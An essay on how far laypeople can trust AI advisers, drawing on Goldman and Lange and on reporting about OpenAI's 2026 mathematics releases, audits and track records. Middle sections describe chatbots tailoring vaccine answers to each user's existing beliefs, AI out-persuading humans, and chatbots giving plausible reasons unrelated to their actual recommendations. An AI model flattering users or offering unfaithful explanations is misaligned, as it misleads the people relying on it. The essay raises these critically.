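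People can rely on AI's answers whichever side is right, but the dispute affects which signs they should use. A parent can learn something from her pediatrician's warmth, because a doctor who cares about her child is more likely to look up what he doesn't know. A chatbot's warm tone may only reflect how its makers trained it. The makers' values also matter because training can build their judgment of how much evidence is enough into every answer.

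### The company's interest in the answer

Scientists also have employers, and people already discount research that a company paid for. But the doctor who advises a patient usually doesn't work for the company that sells the drug. An AI adviser is itself the product, and its owner gains when people rely on it more.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to publish its mathematics. According to the ACS article, the company plans to go public and reportedly hopes for a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. Impressive proofs could persuade investors that its models are close to matching humans at nearly all mental work. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes how OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have turned mathematics into marketing. OpenAI says it tried its model on the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems with million-dollar rewards, only after hearing that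 Anthropic had solved at least one.

A company can also mislead people by publishing only true results and leaving out the failures. If each of the 372 groups answers one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about 9% of the 4,000 problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Including the model's answers would help people decide whether to rely on its next one, because they would show whether it reported that it could not solve most of these problems or produced thousands of false proofs that it presented as correct.

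Companies can also announce a result without releasing the work behind it. In late October 2026 OpenAI claimed that its model had given Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, a rigorous mathematical foundation. Hindustan Times reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided whether they believed it.

How well outside scrutiny works as a remedy depends on what the outsiders can demand. OpenAI consulted an independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the group had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind each result, and not to turn results into marketing. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reports that the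 group had also objected to companies testing closed models on hard mathematical problems at all. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI did not release the prompts or the computing time for specific problems.

The public can also mistake consultation for approval. Engadget wrote that the advisory group had confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the group had not endorsed them. The group called the release only the beginning of human understanding of the work.

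Audits with legal force should do more, because auditors with enough access could examine failures that a company would rather not publish. Illinois will require outside audits of AI developers from 2028. Such audits would be less useful if companies could choose lenient auditors, or if auditors could check only whether a company had followed its own procedures.

Amugongo and colleagues argue that standards and audits alone cannot create trust, because trust grows out of long relationships in which communities have a say. They also warn that companies can adopt ethical principles just for appearance. Both points are reasonable, but they mainly concern whether people will feel trust. An audit that makes a medical chatbot more accurate benefits a parent who uses the chatbot, even if she never hears about the audit.

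### Advice fitted to the listener

Most people know scientists only through the news, but many now talk every day with a chatbot that responds to their own questions in language they understand. Marchal and colleagues expect future systems to remember users' history and preferences for years and anticipate their needs. They think this could make them excellent teachers, but they worry about manipulation.

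AI is already very good at persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

This weakens Goldman's suggestion that a layperson can learn something from watching two experts argue. Coached witnesses already made that test unreliable. A layperson would learn almost nothing from watching a system that can argue either side better than any human, because it would probably win whichever side it took.

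Private conversations with chatbots also escape criticism. When a scientist makes a claim in public, her rivals can hear and challenge it. But if a chatbot gives two neighbors different accounts of the same vaccine, each fitted to what that neighbor already believes, nobody may ever compare them. People find advice more credible when it is what they expected, so a company has some reason to let its chatbot agree with its users.

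But persuasion is useful when the claim is true. A frightened parent may have 20 questions about a vaccine, and her pediatrician may have only ten minutes to answer them. In the experiment by Luettgau and colleagues, at least, chatbots left people better informed about politics.

Daily contact also lets people test a chatbot in ways they can't test a scientist. An electrician can ask it about wiring, where she will spot a mistake, and anyone can ask it for the best argument against its own answer. However, good answers about wiring are only weak evidence that its answers about vaccines are right, and a month of good answers may make her too confident in what it says about questions she can't check.

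### A track record that may not carry over

A track record, the evidence Goldman valued most, is useful only if the adviser stays much the same. A pediatrician with 20 good years of practice will be much the same doctor next week, but companies replace AI models within months. In October 2026, people were examining OpenAI's mathematics with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but a third model had written most of it, and nobody outside the company could test that model.

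A new model can be worse for an experienced user even if it is more accurate on average. Suppose the old model gets 90 of 100 typical questions right, and a nurse has learned to double-check the ten kinds it gets wrong. The new model fixes seven of those but fails on three kinds that the old one got right. Its score rises to 94, but the nurse, who used to catch every error, now misses the three new ones.

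The best reply is that AI can build a new track record much faster than a person can. Testers can put 1,000 medical questions to a model in a day, while a doctor might need years to see that many comparable cases. If the model answers 95% of the questions correctly, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points either way. A company's record may also be some evidence about its new models, just as a good medical school's reputation is some evidence about its new graduates.

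But quick tests work only for questions with known answers. If the question is whether a diet prevents heart disease over 20 years, the model that recommended it will have been replaced long before anyone can judge the advice. The test questions must also resemble what people ask. A model that does well on exam questions may do worse with a tired parent who leaves out half the symptoms.

### Should users replace their own judgment?

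Lange accepts that the case for deferring fully to a better judge seems especially appealing for AI, because some systems are more accurate than experts in narrow fields and never get tired. But he argues that the three usual objections to full deference become stronger when the authority is a machine:

- An expert may overlook something the layperson knows. AI makes this more dangerous because its successes lead people to assume that it has already considered everything.
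- People who defer completely may be unable to escape a corrupt authority. AI can shape what they read and see without their noticing, and Lange thinks it shows few signs of failure, such as hesitation or self-doubt.
- People who give up their own reasons may get no others in return. A doctor can usually explain a diagnosis in terms that colleagues recognize, but some AI systems return only a verdict.

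The first objection is convincing, though patients make the same assumption about eminent doctors. The other two apply better to an image classifier than to a chatbot, which can express doubt and give reasons at length. But a chatbot's stated doubts and reasons may be unreliable. In the Navier–Stokes case, the argument people could read differed from the one the computer had checked. Similarly, a user who asks a chatbot why it recommends a drug may get a plausible explanation that had little to do with the recommendation.

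Lange instead proposes weighing the AI's answer with one's own reasons, deferring by default and holding back on four grounds. He thinks this would help doctors keep their skills, because they would have to stay alert for exceptions. He also thinks few current systems deserve deference by default. Medical imaging systems come close if they have passed rigorous clinical trials, stick to a well-defined task and let doctors question odd results.

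A doctor can probably follow this advice, but a patient will find it much harder. Only testers and auditors can tell her whether a question lies outside the system's tested domain or whether the system is systematically biased. She can find out whether a comparable authority disagrees by asking her doctor, but another chatbot may share the first one's mistakes.

The remaining reason to overrule the system is evidence it did not use, but the more accurate the system is, the stronger that evidence has to be. Suppose she is right 60% of the time and her doctor 90%, like the layperson and expert in the earlier example. When they disagree, the odds are 6 to 1 that the doctor is right, so she should overrule him only for a reason that is more than six times as common when he is wrong as when he is right. If an AI system is right 98% of the time, the odds rise to about 33 to 1. A reason ten times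 as common when the adviser is wrong would therefore justify overruling the doctor but not the system.

This favors nearly full deference, but only if she knows that the system is right 98% of the time on questions like hers. If its real accuracy is 90%, the odds are again only 6 to 1, and she would defer in some cases where she had good reason not to. She may be unable to tell which figure applies. Lange suggests a simpler step that requires no medical knowledge, which is for a user who has a relevant fact to give it to the system and ask again. A parent can mention her child's severe reaction to an earlier dose, and if the system gives the same answer without addressing the reaction, she has a good reason to wait for the pediatrician.
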